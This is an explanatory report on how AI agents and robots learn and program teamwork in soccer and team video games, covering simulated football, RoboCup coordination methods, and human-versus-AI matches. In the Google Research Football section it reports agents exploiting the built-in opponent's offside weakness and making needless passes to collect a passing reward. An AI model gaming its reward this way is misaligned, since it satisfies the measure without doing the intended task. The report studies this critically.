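In the last stage, a population of 16 agents played two against two. They had the same kinds of reward as the spherical players, plus a penalty for behaving too differently from all four drill skills. An agent could act more like the shooting skill when it kicked and return to the running skill afterwards. Both players on a team were copies of the same agent, so they shared any convention from the start, unlike the mixed pairs of 2019.

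In the first 24 hours of match training, the players learned to get up, run and win the ball, and they often crowded around it. After that, one player increasingly went for the ball alone while the other ran upfield for a pass. Match training took six weeks, and the researchers repeated it with three separate populations. They also trained three variants to find out what the players needed.

| Training | Result |
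|---|---|
| All three stages | Best performance, similar in all three populations |
| No rewards for chasing the ball or moving it towards goal | Very poor: players could score but moved slowly and couldn't get up after a fall |
| No drills | Poor: players rolled along the ground in two populations, and in the third they fell on the ball and hit it with their hands |
| All three stages plus two rewards for coordination | Good, but generally worse than without the extra rewards |

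The humanoids therefore needed both the drills and the simple rewards. The experiments don't show whether they needed the imitation stage, because every variant kept the motor module. The two failed variants also provide little evidence about teamwork, since their players never learned to move properly. The spherical players had learned to pass without drills or imitation.

The last variant, which is more informative about teamwork, rewarded players for kicking the ball towards a teammate and for spreading out to control more of the pitch. Its players moved and handled the ball about as well as the others, but the ball travelled towards the opponents' goal about 30% more slowly. Liu and colleagues suggest that the new rewards conflicted with scoring, and that 16 agents were too few for population-based training to balance so many rewards well.

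### Eleven against eleven

In the full match in *Google Research Football*, each player makes 3,000 decisions over five minutes. The simulator offers two rewards. The first is +1 for a goal scored and −1 for a goal conceded. The second is worth up to 1 point for moving the ball forward. It divides the opponents' half into ten regions by distance from the goal and adds 0.1 the first time the team has the ball in each. This second reward is the same whether the team dribbles or passes, and it gives a player no credit for being in a good position until the ball moves.

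By default, a learning agent controls one player at a time and a built-in program moves the rest. More than 1,000 teams entered a 2020 competition with this arrangement, and a system called WeKick won. Its win is little evidence of whether ten separate players can learn to cooperate. Most research with several learning players used much smaller situations, such as three against one, according to *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*.

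In 2023, Song and colleagues trained all ten outfield players from scratch and left the goalkeeper to the built-in program. The players shared one network, but the algorithm treated them as independent learners. Rewarded only for goals, they reached an 80% win rate against the strongest built-in opponent after 4.9 hours of training on 300 processor cores and eight graphics cards. With 128 cores and one graphics card, they needed 15.7 hours, and a run with less data per update never reached 80%.

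These win rates overstate the teams' skill, because the teams won with the all-out charge that exploited the program's weakness at offside. The players relied on this one crude tactic, though they did not crowd the ball. When the researchers rewarded passes, the players made many needless ones and lost the ball. A penalty for losing it discouraged passing altogether, and finding the right balance between the reward and the penalty would have taken too much computation.

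Changing the opponent worked better. The researchers had already trained one team to press, meaning its players stayed close to their opponents. A second team that trained against it learned to pass well, even with simple rewards for goals. Pressing makes it harder for a player to keep the ball alone, so an open teammate becomes more valuable. However, the second team also started from an already skilled network, and no controlled comparison separates that effect from the effect of the opponent.

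TiZero, by contrast, rewarded teamwork directly. *Improving Sample Efficiency in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Simulated Football Games* (Baghi, Sjölund and colleagues, 2025) lists the reward amounts, which all players on a team receive equally.

| Event | Reward | Equivalent to one goal |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring or conceding | +1 or −1 | – |
| Successful pass | +0.05 | 20 passes |
| Team has the ball | +0.0001 per step | More than three full matches |
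| Whole team bunches together | About −0.001 per step | A third of a match |
| Player leaves the field | −0.001 per step | A third of a match |

The other team receives the opposite amount, so the rewards stay zero-sum. In the earlier example, a player who ran into space would now earn a reward as soon as the pass arrived, whether or not a goal followed. Chasing the ball in a group would reduce the whole team's reward.

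Training began with weak opponents and with the players and ball close to the opponents' goal, which made goals frequent. Over ten levels, the opponents became stronger and the starting positions moved back to those of a normal match. Lin and colleagues then alternated two kinds of self-play. One used OpenAI Five's mix of 80% newest and 20% older opponents, and the other used AlphaStar's rule of favouring the opponents that were hardest to beat.

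They also changed how the algorithm limits each update. The usual method limits the change in each player's policy separately. TiZero limits the change in the probability of the team's joint action:

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(\text{joint action})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(\text{joint action})} = \prod_{i=1}^{10} \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_i)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_i)},$$

where $a_i$ is player $i$'s action, given what that player has observed. If all ten players become 5% more likely to repeat what they did, each has changed only a little, but the joint action has become 63% more likely. A limit on the joint action stops the team from changing that much at once.

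TiZero trained for 45 days on 800 processors and two graphics cards. It won 85.0% of its evaluation matches, drew 8.5% and lost 6.5%. TiKick, an earlier system that learned to control all ten players from recordings of WeKick, won 54.3%. TiZero's players passed about 19 times a match, compared with 7 for TiKick's.

TiZero was rewarded for passing, so its passes are limited evidence of learned teamwork. Its 1.3 assists a match, about twice TiKick's figure, are more convincing because those passes led to goals. Lin and colleagues tested the new update rule on cooking and navigation tasks and the self-play scheme on board games, but they report no soccer run without the passing reward or the bunching penalty. How much either contributed is therefore unknown. The humanoid experiments give reason to doubt that such rewards always help.

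Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity*, looked for situations that TiZero handled badly. Their program repeatedly shifted the players and the ball and kept the positions in which a weaker team did better against TiZero than TiZero did against itself. The weaker teams were 48 earlier versions of TiZero and three built-in programs. The search found positions in which TiZero wasted chances near the goal, misjudged offside or scored own goals. Because the search selected for failures, it doesn't show how often they occur in ordinary matches, but it does show that TiZero's good positioning doesn't carry over to every arrangement of players.

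More recent work has tried to make training more efficient or to choose its rewards automatically. Baghi and colleagues, most of them at the games company Electronic Arts, limited training to a few days and gave TiZero's players a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. The bonus depends on the state of the whole match, so an unusual arrangement of players can earn it before anyone scores. This bonus made each training phase 13.3% more data-efficient and improved the players' shooting accuracy. *Vision-Based Generic Potential Function for Policy Alignment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a vision-language model to choose which skill a team should learn next. For one eleven-a-side team, the choice was "Correct formation".

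### From simulation to real robots

Researchers have also transferred learned soccer skills from simulation to real robots, though much of this work doesn't involve teamwork. *Robo-Football From Simulation to Reality* reports that Tuomas Haarnoja and colleagues at Google and the University of Oxford trained an agent for one-against-one matches in simulation, then ran it on real humanoids about 50 centimetres tall. Like AlphaStar, each player competed without teammates. Google DeepMind's *From motor control to embodied intelligence* describes a real robot that learned to dribble with the same kind of motor module as the simulated humanoids.

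*Learning Agile Striker Skills for Humanoid Soccer Robots from Noisy Sensory Input* (Xu, Seo and colleagues, 2025) cites a demonstration of cooperative play by four-legged robots that used hierarchical reinforcement learning. In this approach, one level typically chooses a skill and another carries it out. Four-legged robots are more stable than humanoids, which makes it easier for them to track the ball.

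The humanoid striker in the same paper learned to kick in four training stages. In simulation, a "teacher" policy that knew the exact position of the ball learned to chase it and then to kick it towards a goal. A "student" policy learned to copy the teacher from delayed and inaccurate estimates of where the ball and goal were, and then practised further under those conditions. On a real robot, the student succeeded in 66.7% of its attempts, averaged over five arrangements of ball and goal.

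The policy's inputs describe the robot's own body and movement commands, the ball and the goal, but no other players. Two teammates running it would therefore both go for the ball unless a separate program made one of them stay away.

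## The competition record: three decades of RoboCup soccer

Since the 1990s, RoboCup teams have written programs by hand to decide which robot goes for the ball and where its teammates stand. The yearly tournaments test these programs as parts of complete systems, on robots that fall over, lose radio contact and miscalculate their positions.

### The leagues

RoboCup's *While the World Watches Soccer, Robots Made History in Incheon* (2026) dates the project to 1997, the year the computer Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. The founders wanted a harder problem than chess and aimed for a team of humanoid robots to beat the human world champions at soccer by 2050. Humanoids first competed in 2002, in limited challenges rather than full games. In 2026, RoboCup's contests, which go well beyond soccer, drew 364 teams from 45 countries and regions, according to Tsinghua University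 (2026).

The soccer leagues simplify different parts of the problem. The 2D simulation league leaves out bodies, so teams can concentrate on tactics for eleven players. According to the *Overview* in the rcsoccersim manual, each player is a separate program connected to a central server. A twelfth program, the coach, can watch the game without noise, but the simulator restricts its messages to prevent it from controlling the players centrally. The 3D simulation league adds simulated humanoid bodies. In the Small Size League, overhead cameras track small wheeled robots, and one computer beside the field usually controls a whole team, much like the single coordinator in game theory.

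In the Standard Platform League, every team had to use the same small humanoid robot, the NAO, without modifying it, so teams could differ only in their software. Teams in the Humanoid League chose or built their own robots. RoboCup merged the two leagues in 2026.

### A plan made in the locker room

Players in the early simulation league could exchange few messages during a match, but their programmers could plan as much as they liked beforehand. Stone and Veloso (1999), in *Task Decomposition, Dynamic Role Assignment, and Low-Bandwidth Communication for Real-Time Strategic Teamwork*, therefore gave every player the same "locker-room agreement", a set of rules for situations with little or no chance to communicate. According to Stone (1998), the agreement contained roles and the rules for switching between them, formations made up of several roles, and set plays, which are multi-step plans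 for particular situations such as a free kick.

Suppose the agreement is that the team switches to an attacking formation if it is losing with five minutes left. All players know the score and the time, so they all switch at once without sending a message. In game theory terms, the agreement is a convention that the programmers settle before the game. Most such rules produce the same response whenever the same situation arises, so they usually don't make the team unpredictable.

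Stone and Veloso's team reached the semi-finals of the 29-team RoboCup-97 tournament and outscored its opponents 67–9 over six games. That margin could be due to weak opponents as easily as to good teamwork, so Stone and Veloso's controlled experiments on their team structure and communication method are a better test of whether either one helped.

Facts that players have to perceive for themselves cause more trouble than the score or the clock. If two robots think the ball is in their own half and three think it is not, a rule based on the ball's position will split the team. B-Human, a team from the University of Bremen and the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), has its robots vote on their formation. *B-Human '26* (Hasselbring, Laue and colleagues, 2026) explains that each robot includes its preferred formation in its messages, and all robots adopt the majority's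 choice. The lower-numbered player's vote breaks ties. The robots don't vote on kick-offs, because they choose them from facts they all know.

### Who goes where

A formation sets the players' positions, but the team must still decide which robot takes each one. B-Human uses a rule that *SCRAM* (MacAlpine, Price and Stone, 2015) introduced for simulated soccer. The rule picks the assignment that minimizes the longest distance any robot has to walk. If assignments tie, it compares their second-longest distances, and so on.

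MacAlpine and colleagues give an example with three robots and three positions. Here it is with the distances in metres:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Robot 1** | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **Robot 2** | 1 | 1.41 | 2.24 |
| **Robot 3** | 1.41 | 1 | 1.41 |

Robots 2 and 3 could each take the nearest position and walk only 1 metre, but robot 1 would then have to walk 3 metres to the right. There are six possible assignments:

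| Robot 1 | Robot 2 | Robot 3 | Walks, longest first | Sum of converted distances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Centre | Right | 1.41, 1.41, 1 | 17 |
| Centre | Left | Right | 2, 1.41, 1 | 73 |
| Left | Right | Centre | 2.24, 1, 1 | 130 |
| Centre | Right | Left | 2.24, 2, 1.41 | 200 |
| Right | Left | Centre | 3, 1, 1 | 258 |
| Right | Centre | Left | 3, 1.41, 1.41 | 272 |

The rule picks the top row, where no robot walks more than 1.41 metres. The longest walk matters because the formation has a gap until the last robot arrives. MacAlpine and colleagues also proved that robots following this rule never collide, and that the best assignment stays the best while they walk, so they don't keep swapping places. The proof treats robots as points that move in straight lines at the same constant speed. Real robots don't move exactly this way, and B-Human adds a small bonus for keeping the previous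 assignment.

Each B-Human robot works out the assignment for the whole team, which helps only if they all get the same answer. Each robot therefore uses the position it last sent to its teammates, even when it has a newer estimate. B-Human's *Data Minimization Challenge* adds that robots compress and decompress their own data before such calculations, so that they all work with the same rounding errors.

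The last column of the table shows how to find the best row without checking them all. Sort the nine distances from shortest to longest, number them from 0, and give equal distances the lowest number in their group. Then replace each distance by $2^i$, where $i$ is its number:

$$1 \to 2^0 = 1, \quad 1.41 \to 2^3 = 8, \quad 2 \to 2^6 = 64, \quad 2.24 \to 2^7 = 128, \quad 3 \to 2^8 = 256.$$

Each converted distance is larger than the sum of all the shorter ones, so shortening the short walks can't make up for a longer one. The assignment with the smallest sum is therefore the best one under the rule, and the Hungarian method, a standard algorithm from 1955, finds it quickly.

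Six field players can be assigned to positions in 720 ways, and B-Human's older program checked them all. With ten players there are 3,628,800 assignments, and checking them took about 150 milliseconds on a desktop computer. The robots' software runs 60 times a second, which leaves less than 17 milliseconds per cycle. For eleven-a-side soccer, B-Human therefore switched to the Hungarian method, which is roughly 7,000 times faster. MacAlpine and colleagues had published its use for simulated players eleven years earlier.

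### Leaving the ball to one robot

The robots also need a shared picture of the field. B-Human's robots send one another their positions, their destinations and their information about the ball. Each robot combines these messages with its own camera's view of its teammates, in case messages go missing. The messages don't include opponents' positions, so two teammates can reach different conclusions about whether a pass is open.

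One robot then gets the job of playing the ball. Each robot estimates how long every teammate would need to get behind the ball and face the opponents' goal, adding time for any that have fallen. The current ball player gets a bonus, which stops two robots from handing the job back and forth. Because the estimates can differ from robot to robot, Hasselbring and colleagues tuned the rule so that a mistake is more likely to send two robots to the ball than none.

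Until 2022, if a B-Human robot left its position to chase the ball, a teammate took over that position. Now the robot keeps its assigned place in the formation while it chases, and the others stay where they are needed. This spreads the team out and makes passing worthwhile. Learning agents needed long training to stop crowding the ball, whereas B-Human's programmers could rule most of it out.

Each of the other robots looks for the best spot in its own area of the field, using a formula for its role. A defender's formula, for example, favours places between the ball and its own goal. To rate a pass, the robot with the ball multiplies the estimated chance that the pass arrives by the estimated chance that the receiver then scores. A pass with an 80% chance of reaching a teammate who has a 30% chance of scoring from there is rated 0.24. The robot prefers that pass to a shot with a 20% chance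 of scoring. It also slightly favours the teammate it had already picked.

### Rationing messages

In the Standard Platform League, each robot could once send a message every second. In 2022 the league instead gave each team a message budget for the whole game, which cut traffic to about a fifth of its previous level, according to DFKI's *RoboCup German Open 2022* (2022). By 2023 the budget was 1,200 messages, enough for each of seven robots to send one every seven seconds in a 20-minute game. Under the RoboCup Technical Committee's *RoboCup Standard Platform League (NAO) Rule Book* (2024), a team that went over the limit finished the game with 0 goals, however many it had scored. The committee planned to lower the limit further to encourage robots to send messages only when something important happened.

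B-Human's robots weigh how useful a new message would be against how much of the message budget is left. For example, a robot is not allowed to shoot after a set play until a teammate has touched the ball, so the first robot to kick announces it immediately, while later kicks are reported in the next regular message. The team also shrank its messages to 34 bytes, partly by dropping quickly outdated reports of other robots.

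Rationing messages also caused problems. In knock-out games, B-Human's robots often exceeded their message allowance after a goal and then sent nothing for 15 to 30 seconds. B-Human's *Communication* describes the 2025 fix, which lets robots over their allowance keep sending messages, but more slowly, as long as the team is within the overall limit.

In *Multi Robot Coordination in Highly Dynamic Environments* (2025), each robot runs its own auction, bidding for tasks on behalf of the whole team. It predicts what its teammates are doing when it hasn't heard from them, and sends messages only after certain events. In tests based on RoboCup matches, fewer robots duplicated a teammate's job.

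B-Human passed the ball more often in 2022 than before while sending fewer messages, and won all seven of its games at RoboCup by a total of 48–0. Those scores cannot show that the new behaviour was responsible, because every opponent also had to cut its messages. Röfer, Laue and colleagues (2023), in *B-Human 2022*, isolated the behaviour's effect only in simulation, where the new behaviour had a significantly better average goal difference than the old one.

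The merged league raised the budget to 12,000 messages for 2026. RoboCup set a generous limit so that teams from the old Humanoid League could get used to having one. Some teams may still have struggled to stay within it. On 3 July, during the tournament, the RoboCup Humanoid Soccer League warned teams in *GameController and message limit* (2026) that it would accept no excuse for exceeding the limit. B-Human now sends messages at regular intervals but kept the design that tolerates missing ones, because the limit may fall again and wireless links often fail at competitions.

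### Incheon 2026

RoboCup 2026 took place in Incheon, South Korea, from 30 June to 6 July. The merged Humanoid Soccer League has three divisions, which limit the size and weight of the robots. RoboCup Humanoid Soccer League's *Results 2026* (2026) gives these results:

| Division | Teams | Winner | Final | Third place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 18 | Invic (Wuhan University) | 6–3 against Hamburg Bit-Bots | GeoHBots |
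| Middle | 16 | B-Human | 6–0 against HTWK Robots | Rhoban |
| Large | 22 | Tsinghua Hephaestus (Tsinghua University) | 6–2 against CAU Mountain&Sea | Water |

In the Small Division, single matches were a poor guide to which team was better. Hamburg Bit-Bots had beaten Invic 2–1 earlier in the week. CAU Mountain&Sea beat GeoHBots 7–1 in the preliminary rounds, then lost to them 6–5 in the match for third place. There is much less doubt about the other two winners. Tsinghua Hephaestus beat the runner-up 6–2 twice, and B-Human won all eight of its matches, scoring 73 goals and conceding 3. B-Human was less dominant outside the Middle Division. University of Bremen's *New Robots, New League* (2026) reports that the team lost a Large Division match to HTWK Robots at the German Open in March before winning that title as well.

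On 5 July, B-Human and HTWK Robots, from Leipzig, played the first eleven-against-eleven match between humanoid robots, and B-Human won 4–0. The match lasted one half, according to DFKI's *Germany’s Human Soccer Team Is Out, Bremen’s Robots Are World Champions* (2026), although RoboCup calls it a "full" match. The field measured 22 by 14 metres, less than a twentieth of the area of a professional pitch. B-Human wrote a separate set of formations for the match, and Hasselbring and colleagues list better eleven-a-side tactics among their next tasks. The match is good evidence that eleven physical robots can divide up a field in real time, but one half against one opponent is not enough to judge how well they did it.

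UT Austin Villa, a team from the University of Texas, had won nine of ten 3D simulation titles between 2011 and 2021. At RoboCup 2026 in Incheon, it came fourth in the Large Division, playing three against three. Davidson (2026), in *UT Austin Villa Finishes Strong at RoboCup 2026*, describes an error in its code for indirect free kicks, from which a team may not score directly. Passing was the right response to this rule, but the code assumed a teammate was available, so the robot taking the kick repeatedly tried to pass even when it had no teammates left on the field. The team later said that more testing in simulation would have saved it a lot of debugging.

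It had also practised with only two robots at home and had to borrow a third, which had different cameras and firmware. B-Human's software, by contrast, can field any number of players from one to eleven. Its plans specify which positions to leave empty when robots are missing, and the remaining players' areas grow to fill the gap.

### Learned movement and programmed teamwork

B-Human's 2026 system shows where learning had replaced hand-written code by then, and where it had not:

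| Task | Method |
|---|---|
| Walking, kicking and getting up | Reinforcement learning |
| Spotting the ball and other robots | Neural network trained on labelled images |
| Estimating positions and tracking the ball | Programmed statistical filters |
| Choosing a formation | Programmed conditions and a vote |
| Assigning positions and the ball player | Programmed comparison of distances and times |
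| Passing, shooting or dribbling | Programmed ratings |

In *Team Description for RoboCup 2026*, Röfer, Laue and colleagues (2026) describe how a robot learned to kick in simulation by practising walking up to a ball from any distance and sending it in a given direction at a given speed. The program that decides on a pass can then just specify the direction and speed. UT Austin Villa also combined programmed coordination with learned movement. Davidson (2026) reports in *On the Road to RoboCup 2026 with UT Austin Villa* that the team's robots learned by themselves to kick with the inner side of the foot, which is flatter than the front.

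Some teams have made more use of learning. BadgerBots named team coordination and strategy developed with deep reinforcement learning as its main contribution when it announced its use of B-Human's 2022 code. *Reinforcement Learning Within the Classical Robotics Stack* (2024) describes learned behaviours built into an otherwise conventional soccer program for the Standard Platform League. But the team that won all its Middle Division matches in 2026 had programmed its teamwork by hand.

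B-Human's own side credits its robots' movements as well as their team play, so its success doesn't show that programmed teamwork is better. DFKI says that the team's self-developed movements gave it a "decisive advantage", since many opponents used the ones supplied by the robot's manufacturer. Hasselbring and colleagues name both the new movements and the team play that B-Human had developed over years with the NAO robot. All Middle Division teams used the same robot, the Booster K1, so better hardware cannot explain the wins. To separate the effects of movement and team play, B-Human would have to play with the manufacturer's movements, or an opponent would have to play with B-Human's.

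Some rival systems also share code, which a table of results doesn't show. B-Human publishes most of its code every year, and at least 35 teams have built on it or used parts of it. When one of these teams loses to B-Human, the two may be running much of the same software, so the result is better evidence about the parts that differ than about the design as a whole.

RoboCup has also run contests aimed more directly at teamwork. In a passing challenge from the RoboCup Small Size League (2025), two teams compete to complete as many passes as possible. Each team plays two games against different opponents, to reduce the effect of any one opponent on its score. Passing still depends on accurate kicks as well as coordination. Teammates in the challenge also run software from the same group, unlike those in RoboCup's drop-in player competition.

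## Matches against people: what winning shows about teamwork

RoboCup's programs compete with other programs. OpenAI Five and the Capture the Flag agents also played against people, who had learned teamwork outside the systems' training. Both systems usually won, but better teamwork is only one possible reason. The people reacted more slowly and took in less information at once, and many of the Capture the Flag players had a stranger for a partner.

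### OpenAI Five against professionals

Berner and colleagues list 24 major games against human teams in a table, with the length of each game in minutes. OpenAI Five won 19 of them.

| Date | Opponents | Games won | Games lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | An internal team and an audience team | 15, 21, 32, 24 | – |
| 5 August 2018 | A team of commentators | 22, 25 | 36 |
| 9 August 2018 | Team Secret | 17 | 49, 39 |
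| 22–23 August 2018 | Pain Gaming and Chinese Legends | – | 52, 46 |
| October 2018 | Team Lithium | 49, 48, 32 | – |
| January 2019 | SG Esports | 24, 25, 28, 26 | – |
| February 2019 | Alliance | 17, 32, 28 | – |
| April 2019 | OG, the world champions | 38, 21 | – |

The two losses in late August came at The International, Dota 2's yearly world championship. Until then, OpenAI Five had won only games shorter than 32 minutes and lost only games longer than 35. According to Berner and colleagues, early in training its heroes sought out large group fights instead of gathering resources for later. They won quickly if the fights went well, but fell far behind if the other team avoided fighting early. Group fights take coordination, so the 2018 agents probably had some teamwork but lost because they were poor at long games. By October they could win those too, as the first two games against Team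 Lithium show.

The rules also changed. Up to 9 August, each team had several couriers, the units that carry items from the shop to the heroes. On 18 August, OpenAI switched to the usual single courier and removed observations labelled "cheating" in its change log, which gave the bots information a human player could not see. The earlier wins are therefore weaker evidence than the twelve consecutive wins after The International.

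Two wins against OG would be weak evidence on their own, since a team exactly as strong as OG would win both games a quarter of the time. A team evenly matched with its opponents would win twelve games in a row about once in 4,000 tries. But none of the four teams that OpenAI Five beat in its twelve-game winning run played more than four of those games, so they had little chance to study how it played.

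### Four days of public games

From 18 to 21 April 2019, anyone could play against OpenAI Five online. It won 7,215 of 7,257 games, or 99.4%. OpenAI counted 3,140 abandoned games as wins, including some that people left right after the teams had picked their heroes. Without these games, the record is 4,075 wins in 4,117 games, or 99.0%. That figure probably slightly understates OpenAI Five's strength, because people tended to leave when they were losing.

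The win rate is better evidence of the range of opponents than of their quality. The 3,193 teams played an average of 2.3 games each, and most had no chance to try an idea, see it fail and improve it. Twenty-nine teams won at least once. GamesBeat reports that these teams won 24% of their games, which would mean they played about 175 games in total, or six per team. They may have been better than the rest, but they also had more chances because they played more games.

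The first human win against OpenAI's Dota 2 bot came after 459 games. According to ONE Esports, the winners were Alpha Red, a professional team from Thailand, who won in 45 minutes. One team took 10 of the 42 human wins, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019). The other 28 winning teams shared the remaining 32 wins, so at least 24 of them won exactly once.

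### Information, heroes and scripts

OpenAI Five's average reaction time was 217 milliseconds. People need about 250 in a simple laboratory test and probably longer in a real game. The networks also received everything they could observe at every step, while a person has to click through the map and menus to find the same facts. Suppose a team wants to attack as soon as all five heroes have their strongest abilities ready. Each of OpenAI Five's networks receives this information immediately. Human players must check on their teammates or ask them, so their attack may come a second late. To a spectator, the faster attack would look like better teamwork. Berner and colleagues doubt that complete information distorted the comparison much, but they report no experiment that tests this.

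The limit of 17 heroes helped OpenAI Five before the game started. In a draft, teams take turns picking heroes, and good players know which ones work well together. OpenAI Five used a program to draft instead of learning how. The program took the network's estimated chance of winning each of the 4,900,896 possible match-ups and picked the hero that left the team best off against the opponents' best replies. Irpan (2019) points out that this shortcut depends on the small pool. With all 117 heroes, there would be about 22 quadrillion match-ups.

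In the first game against OG, OpenAI Five's estimate of its chance of winning rose from 52.8% to 65.1% after OG's first pick, before play began. The estimate is based on games in which OpenAI Five controlled both sides, and OG's players used some heroes differently, so it may be wrong for this match. If it is roughly right, the draft gave OpenAI Five a substantial advantage that did not come from cooperation between its heroes.

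The small hero pool may not have been essential to OpenAI's method. In small training runs, expanding the pool to 80 heroes slowed early learning by only about 20%. But those runs stopped far below professional level, so they don't show how a team trained on 80 heroes would have done against OG.

Hand-written rules also made some decisions during the game. They chose which items to buy, which to keep at hand and which abilities to improve, and they controlled the courier. One rule decided which heroes would spend gold on items for the whole team, such as wards, which let the team see part of the map. In human teams, the poorest heroes usually buy these items. OpenAI's program followed this custom, using the network's prediction of which heroes would end the game poorest, so the agents never had to learn who should make this sacrifice. Berner and colleagues believe that the agents could have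 played better without the hand-written rules.

### Forty people in Capture the Flag

Jaderberg and colleagues recruited 40 people with experience of first-person games and divided them into five tournaments of eight. Each person played two practice games against scripted opponents and then seven games with randomly assigned partners and opponents, who could be people or agents. Nobody told the players which were agents, and they were not allowed to talk. Every game used a map that was new to both the people and the agents.

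No human pair beat a pair of the full FTW agents in the tournament. On average, human pairs captured 16 fewer flags than the agents per five-minute game.

But the tournament was a lopsided comparison of teamwork. The people had to cooperate in silence with partners they had just met. The agents were also silent, but their whole population had trained that way. The tournament was a fair test of agents against strangers who cannot communicate, but human teams rarely choose to play that way.

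### How much speed and aim explain

The agents also had better aim and faster reactions. Their tags hit 80% of the time, compared with 48% for people. They attempted a tag an average of 258 milliseconds after an opponent came into view, compared with 559 for people. But people had sharper images and finer controls, and they made 17% of their tags at long range, compared with 0.5% for the agents.

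The researchers weakened the agents in several ways to see how much these advantages mattered. In most of the tests, the agents played against a pair of medium-strength bots, the scripted players that come with Quake III Arena.

| Change to the agents | Opponents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | Bots | Agents won about 100% |
| Accuracy cut to 40% | Bots | Agents won about 90% |
| Average time to a successful tag raised to 375 ms | Bots | No effect on win rate |
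| Average time to a successful tag raised to 448 ms | Bots | Agents won 85% |
| Trained with a 267 ms delay in what they saw | Strong human players | People won 21% |

With human-level accuracy, the agents still beat the bots more often than people did, but their average lead in flags was about the same as people's. Aim therefore accounts for much of the margin in those games, though not every win. The tests of slower tagging are less informative because people took 627 milliseconds to make a successful tag, and the weakened agents were always faster.

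The last row is the best control, because the agents had time in training to adapt to the delay and then faced people. Jaderberg and colleagues chose 267 milliseconds to match reported human reaction times. Adding that delay to the original agents' 258 milliseconds would give about 525 milliseconds for an attempted tag, close to the human figure. Strong players won 21% of the time against the delayed agents, compared with the roughly 3% implied by the published ratings for the original ones. Faster reactions were clearly part of the agents' advantage, but the agents kept most of it with the delay. Better aim could still explain some of what remained.

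The agents' advantage could also come from finding the way through a new maze faster than a person can. One-against-one games on the same maps would have helped separate this from cooperation, since an equally large advantage without teammates could hardly be due to teamwork. Playing alone, AlphaStar reached Grandmaster, the top league on StarCraft II's public ladder, with all three races and ranked above 99.8% of rated human players. Beating people at a fast and complicated game is therefore not in itself evidence of cooperation.

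### What people found when they could study the agents

DeepMind also asked two professional games testers to look for weaknesses. They played as a team against a fixed pair of FTW agents and could talk to each other. On a single complex map that the agents had not trained on, the testers were winning consistently after six hours. They had studied and mapped the agents' preferred routes and worked out how to capture flags while staying out of the agents' way, a plan that took precise communication to carry out.

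When the map changed every game, the testers won only 25% of games and drew 6.3%, even after twelve hours of practice in total. They could still talk to each other, but that was not enough to win most games. They also needed to know where the agents would go, and they had no time to learn this on a new map.

In theory, a shared source of randomness lets a team coordinate while staying hard to predict. The FTW agents were predictable enough for two testers to chart their routes by hand. Being unpredictable would have helped the agents little in training, because the maps kept changing and no opponent could learn their habits on one map over many games. In the matches against the testers, only the testers learned from one game to the next.

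The fixed-map result is also some of the best evidence in these matches that teamwork matters in Capture the Flag. The testers presumably had no advantage in reactions or aim, so they must have won through planning and coordination. DeepMind did not have them repeat the strategy without talking, so it is harder to tell how much coordination contributed.

The public Dota 2 games tested the same weakness less thoroughly. OpenAI already knew that clever strategies could beat its earlier one-against-one bot, and it opened the games partly to find out whether they could also beat OpenAI Five. The team with ten wins may have found such a strategy, or it may have been very good. Most other successful teams won only once, which is easier to attribute to an unusually good game. Either way, 42 losses in 7,257 games don't show that OpenAI Five was hard to exploit. The Capture the Flag agents also looked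 nearly unbeatable until two people spent six hours on one map.

### Later matches

Tencent, the Chinese games company, addressed the problem of the small hero pool by training agents to play 40 heroes in Honor of Kings, a five-against-five phone game similar to Dota 2. Its researchers reported in 2020 that the agents had won 40 of 42 games against professional players. The larger pool makes it less likely that a few well-rehearsed line-ups explain the wins, but faster reactions or better information could still explain them.

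A match announced for 2026 would address those two explanations. In November 2025, Elon Musk challenged the best human team in League of Legends, another five-against-five game, to play Grok 5, a general-purpose model from his company xAI. VnExpress' *Elon Musk challenges top League of Legends team to face AI Grok* reports that, under the rules, the model would see the game only through a camera pointed at a monitor and would react and click no faster than a person. Musk said Grok 5 was designed to play any game by reading the instructions and experimenting, so it would also differ greatly from agents trained on years' worth of matches in a single game.

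The reigning champions, T1, accepted. Their star player, Lee "Faker" Sang-hyeok, said in December 2025 that he believed they could win. *Elon Musk's Grok AI vs Faker*, in the International Business Times, reported that nobody had confirmed a date by April 2026, and no result appears to have come out by early December 2026. The reported rules don't specify whether one copy of Grok would control all five characters or five copies would control one each. If one copy controlled all five, even a clear win over T1 would involve no cooperation between separate AI players.

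## Partner-swap tests: playing with unfamiliar teammates

A team made up of copies of one agent can coordinate perfectly and still fail when one of them gets a new partner. To test for this, researchers take an agent out of the team it trained with and pair it with a person or with an agent from another training run.

### Left or right

Suppose two soccer players break through the defence. One passes to the left or right without looking, and the other runs to one side to meet the ball. They score if they pick the same side.

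| | Teammate runs left | Teammate runs right |
|---|---|---|
| **Pass goes left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Pass goes right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Copies of one network share a convention, so they score every time, and training them together for longer does not reveal that the convention is arbitrary.

Now suppose that two of four training runs settled on the left and two on the right. In self-play, every pair scores 1. In cross-play, which pairs agents from separate training runs, each agent has three possible partners and only one of them uses the same side, so the average is 1/3. For $S$ runs, with $J(i,j)$ the average score when a player from run $i$ joins one from run $j$, the two measures are

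$$\text{SP} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_i J(i,i), \qquad \text{XP} = \frac{1}{S(S-1)}\sum_{i \neq j} J(i,j).$$

Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) explain in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* that a large gap between agents' scores with their own partners and with unfamiliar ones means the agents rely on arbitrary conventions. Here the gap is 2/3. Lack of skill can't explain it, because every agent was perfect with its own partner.

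Cross-play is one test of ad hoc teamwork, a problem that Peter Stone and colleagues set out in 2010. *JaxAHT* follows their definition, in which an agent must coordinate with competent teammates whose behaviour it doesn't know and with whom it can't plan beforehand. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this from zero-shot coordination, in which the unfamiliar teammates have trained with the same algorithm.

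### Mixed teams in Dota 2, Capture the Flag and RoboCup

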